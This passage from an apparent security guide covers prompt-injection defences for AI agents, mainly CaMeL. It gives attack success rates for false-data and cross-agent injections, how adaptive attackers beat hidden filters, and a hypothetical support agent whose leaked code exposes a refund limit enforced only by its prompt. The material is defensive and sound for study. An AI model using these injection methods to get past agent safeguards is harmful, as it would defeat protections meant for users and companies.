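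A secure agent arguably should not complete some of the lost tasks alone. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent does what the attacker wants by following the user's request. CaMeL can refuse or ask the user. The benchmark has no user to answer and counts both responses as failures, so these figures probably overstate the loss in a product where the user is present. They also don't account for the annoyance of being asked.

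The loss in task completion also depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, with no policies beyond the separation of plan and data. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing one, so the researchers also had to add a full description of every tool's output. Without these descriptions, a builder will measure a larger loss than necessary.

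### What later work found

CaMeL has held up well against attackers who adapt. Of the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, it was the most effective overall, though it reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Garby and colleagues trace the two injections recorded as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation to a payment document that the user had told the agent to follow, and to a scoring rule that counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack.

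Data tracking has been less reliable. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's code, although the Frontier Model Forum's brief states that CaMeL always tracks where each piece of data came from. The interpreter could lose a tag when untrusted text became part of a longer string, and it missed some information that a program reveals by taking one branch instead of another. They wrote their own interpreter, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. An agent built on it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. The agent's planning model is allowed to approve a specific use of untrusted data in advance, which explains both the higher completion rate and the two successful attacks. In both attacks, the user had again told the agent to pay as a file instructed.

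False data is harder to defend against than false instructions. An attacker can write text that the agent mistakes for a trusted fact, such as the name of a comment's author, without asking for any action. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found that GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2% of injected instructions, but 49.1% of the false-data attacks succeeded against it. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of the false-data attacks through, partly because of a bug that dropped tags, while its strict mode stopped them all. For a recent model, much of what CaMeL adds may come from its data policies, which are also its most burdensome part.

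CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read a database and included a summary in a request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted user input, including an instruction hidden in the database. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the tags attached. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. A CaMeL design with sub-agents therefore also needs to protect the messages between them.

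CaMeL suits some agents poorly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents kept at most 57% of leading models' usual performance, and a deceptive web page could still steer the program into the wrong one of its planned branches. *INFUSE* (2026) tried a CaMeL-style control on agents that work through a shell and measured no clear gain in security, although this result covers only its own adaptation. Coding agents are also a poor fit, because the right next edit often depends on an error message that nobody could have predicted. A sandbox without secrets is more practical for them, while CaMeL is a better choice for an agent with a few dangerous tools and a limited range of requests.

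Running CaMeL also takes continuing work. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that each tool needs a policy and a company with hundreds of tools will struggle to keep the policies consistent. The second model adds delay and expense. CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest, and a company running a public support agent can't rely on that.

### Measures that lose value once known

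Whether a defence remains useful after a leak depends on what a reader of the source can do with the information.

| Measure | What a reader of the source learns | What the company has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit on the server | The amount, if the client displays it | Nothing |
| Tags on untrusted data | Any gaps in the tracking | The gaps |
| Random codes created for each session | The method, but no current code | Nothing |
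| Hidden list of blocked phrases | Which wording to avoid | The list, and preferably where it runs |
| Decoy tool | Which tool to avoid | The decoy |

A scaffold can defend against false data by adding a random code to the name of each genuine field. An attacker can't predict the code, so imitation fields lack it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, this reduced the success rate of attacks on one common data format from 31–43%, depending on the model, to 3% or less. On web pages, attacks mostly worked again when the attacker had the right code, so the code must be kept secret, like a cryptographic key, and the scaffold must create a new one each time. In the study's full agent test, however, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded, mainly by adding false entries to lists that the agent processed as a whole.

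A hidden filter can lose its value without any leak. In *AutoDojo*, six rounds of revision raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o mini. Filters and decoys can still catch careless attackers, and a decoy that catches one also warns the company. But a company should be able to replace them from its server within hours, and they should never be the only safeguard against a dangerous action.

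### Checking the package before release

A source map is easy to detect by checking the finished package. InfoQ lists three ordinary precautions for npm: excluding map files by name, listing the files allowed in the package, and doing a trial run that shows the package's contents without publishing it. A list of allowed files is safer than a list of exclusions, because an exclusion works only if someone has foreseen the mistake. The list should name exact files, because allowing everything in the build folder also allows any source map the build tool puts there.

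The publishing system can run these checks on the built package:

```
for file in unpack(package):
    if file.path not in ALLOWED_FILES:
        stop("unexpected file")
    if has_source_map(file) or has_credential(file):
        stop("private material")
if size(package) > 1.2 × size(last_release):
    stop("unusual growth")
publish(package)
```

The content search is necessary because a build tool can embed a source map inside a program file that is on the list. The size alarm is a second check that is easy to add. In most packages it would catch a map as large as Claude Code's, but it would never catch a 40-character access key. The 20% threshold is only a starting point, and a team that gets false alarms every week should adjust it before people learn to ignore the alarm.

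The last step of the release should publish the same archive that the checks examined. If the system rebuilds the package after the checks, a changed setting could put the source map back in. The checks should run where no single employee can skip them. When a release needs a new file, a second person can approve adding it to the list of permitted files.

Checking a package isn't enough if it links to something private, as InfoQ reports Claude Code's source map did. Storage for source code should require a login, and a scheduled test from outside the company's network can confirm that it does.

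### Responding in order

After a leak, a company can't recall the copies. It can limit what people are able to do with them, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Withdraw the package and close any storage it links to. Save a copy and the download logs first, because investigators will need them. Publish a clean version at once so that users and automatic builds have something to install.
2. Replace every exposed credential. Deleting a key from the code doesn't disable it, so the company has to revoke it, issue a new one and search the logs for use by strangers. If the package contains a working key, someone should start on this while a colleague withdraws the package.
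3. Review the exposed code for known, unfixed flaws. Start with open security reports, fixes that exist but are switched off, and comments that describe a shortcut. Then have AI agents search the rest, since outsiders will do the same that evening.
4. Ship patches, beginning with flaws that a stranger can use without access to the victim's machine. If a flaw will take days to fix, switch off the affected feature. A server can also refuse dangerous requests from old versions.
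5. Warn users about fake copies. The warning should give the official download address and state that the company will never offer the leaked source. It can go out on the first day, before the patches are ready, because criminals may need only hours to produce a fake.
6. Decide on takedowns. This can wait until last, because attackers will already have the code. Check first that the notice won't also remove legitimate projects, as Anthropic's did.

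The company should also tell its users what leaked and what didn't. If it is still searching the logs, it should say when it will give its next update, because users will lose more trust in the company if it has to withdraw a reassurance than if it makes them wait a little longer.

### A support agent's code leaks

Suppose a company called Pellworth sells accounting software to 20,000 small firms. A support agent inside the program reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. On Monday at nine, Pellworth releases version 4.2 with a source map in the package. A customer reports the source map at three that afternoon.

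The source contains five things that matter:

- The system prompt sets a refund limit of $200 a day for each customer. Nothing else enforces it.
- An access key opens an archive of old support messages.
- If the order lookup takes too long, the client approves the refund anyway. A comment says that someone will fix this later.
- A filter blocks 60 suspicious phrases.
- A decoy tool alerts the security team when anyone calls it.

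Pellworth withdraws version 4.2, publishes a clean 4.2.1 and revokes the key. The archive's logs show that a stranger downloaded 300 messages on Monday afternoon. The leak is now also a data breach, so Pellworth brings in its lawyers and prepares to notify the affected customers.

Pellworth must next decide how to protect refunds. It could quickly add the $200 limit to its server and leave the lookup flaw until the next client update a week later. If 50 dishonest customers claimed the maximum every day until then, they could take 50 × $200 × 7 = $70,000. Staff could instead approve every refund by hand, which would take about 67 hours a week at 400 refunds a week and ten minutes each. Pellworth chooses staff approval because a few delayed refunds are easier to put right than a week of fraud.

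The lasting fix is for the server to look up the order, confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer and apply the limit. If the lookup fails, the server refuses the refund. This protects Pellworth even from customers who never install the update or have modified their copy of the program.

Pellworth can borrow CaMeL's structure, but adding CaMeL unchanged would not have solved the problem, because it trusts the user and here the user may be the attacker. Most support requests are of a few familiar kinds, so Pellworth's engineers write a fixed plan for each. In the refund plan, the model only extracts an order number from the customer's message. The message cannot add steps, and the server checks the number before any money moves.

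| What leaked | Within a day | Within a week | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Withdraw it, publish a clean version, warn users about fakes | Add the list of allowed files, content search and size alarm | Plant a harmless source map in a trial release and confirm that the checks stop it |
| Archive key | Revoke it and search the logs | Notify affected customers, sooner if the law requires it | Keep all such keys on the server and make them expire quickly |
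| Refund limit and lookup flaw | Have staff approve every refund | Move both checks to the server | Introduce fixed plans and test every check by making it fail |
| Blocked phrases | Watch for unusual requests | Change the list and move it to the server | Test it with attackers who can revise their attempts |
| Decoy tool | Treat its silence as no evidence of safety | Replace it | Supply decoys from the server and change them regularly |
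| Copies of the source | Record where they are | Send notices for exact copies on large sites | Stop searching unless a competitor uses the code |

At the end of the month, Pellworth hires two testers and gives only one of them the leaked source. It then compares what they find to see whether any part of the agent still depends on secrecy.
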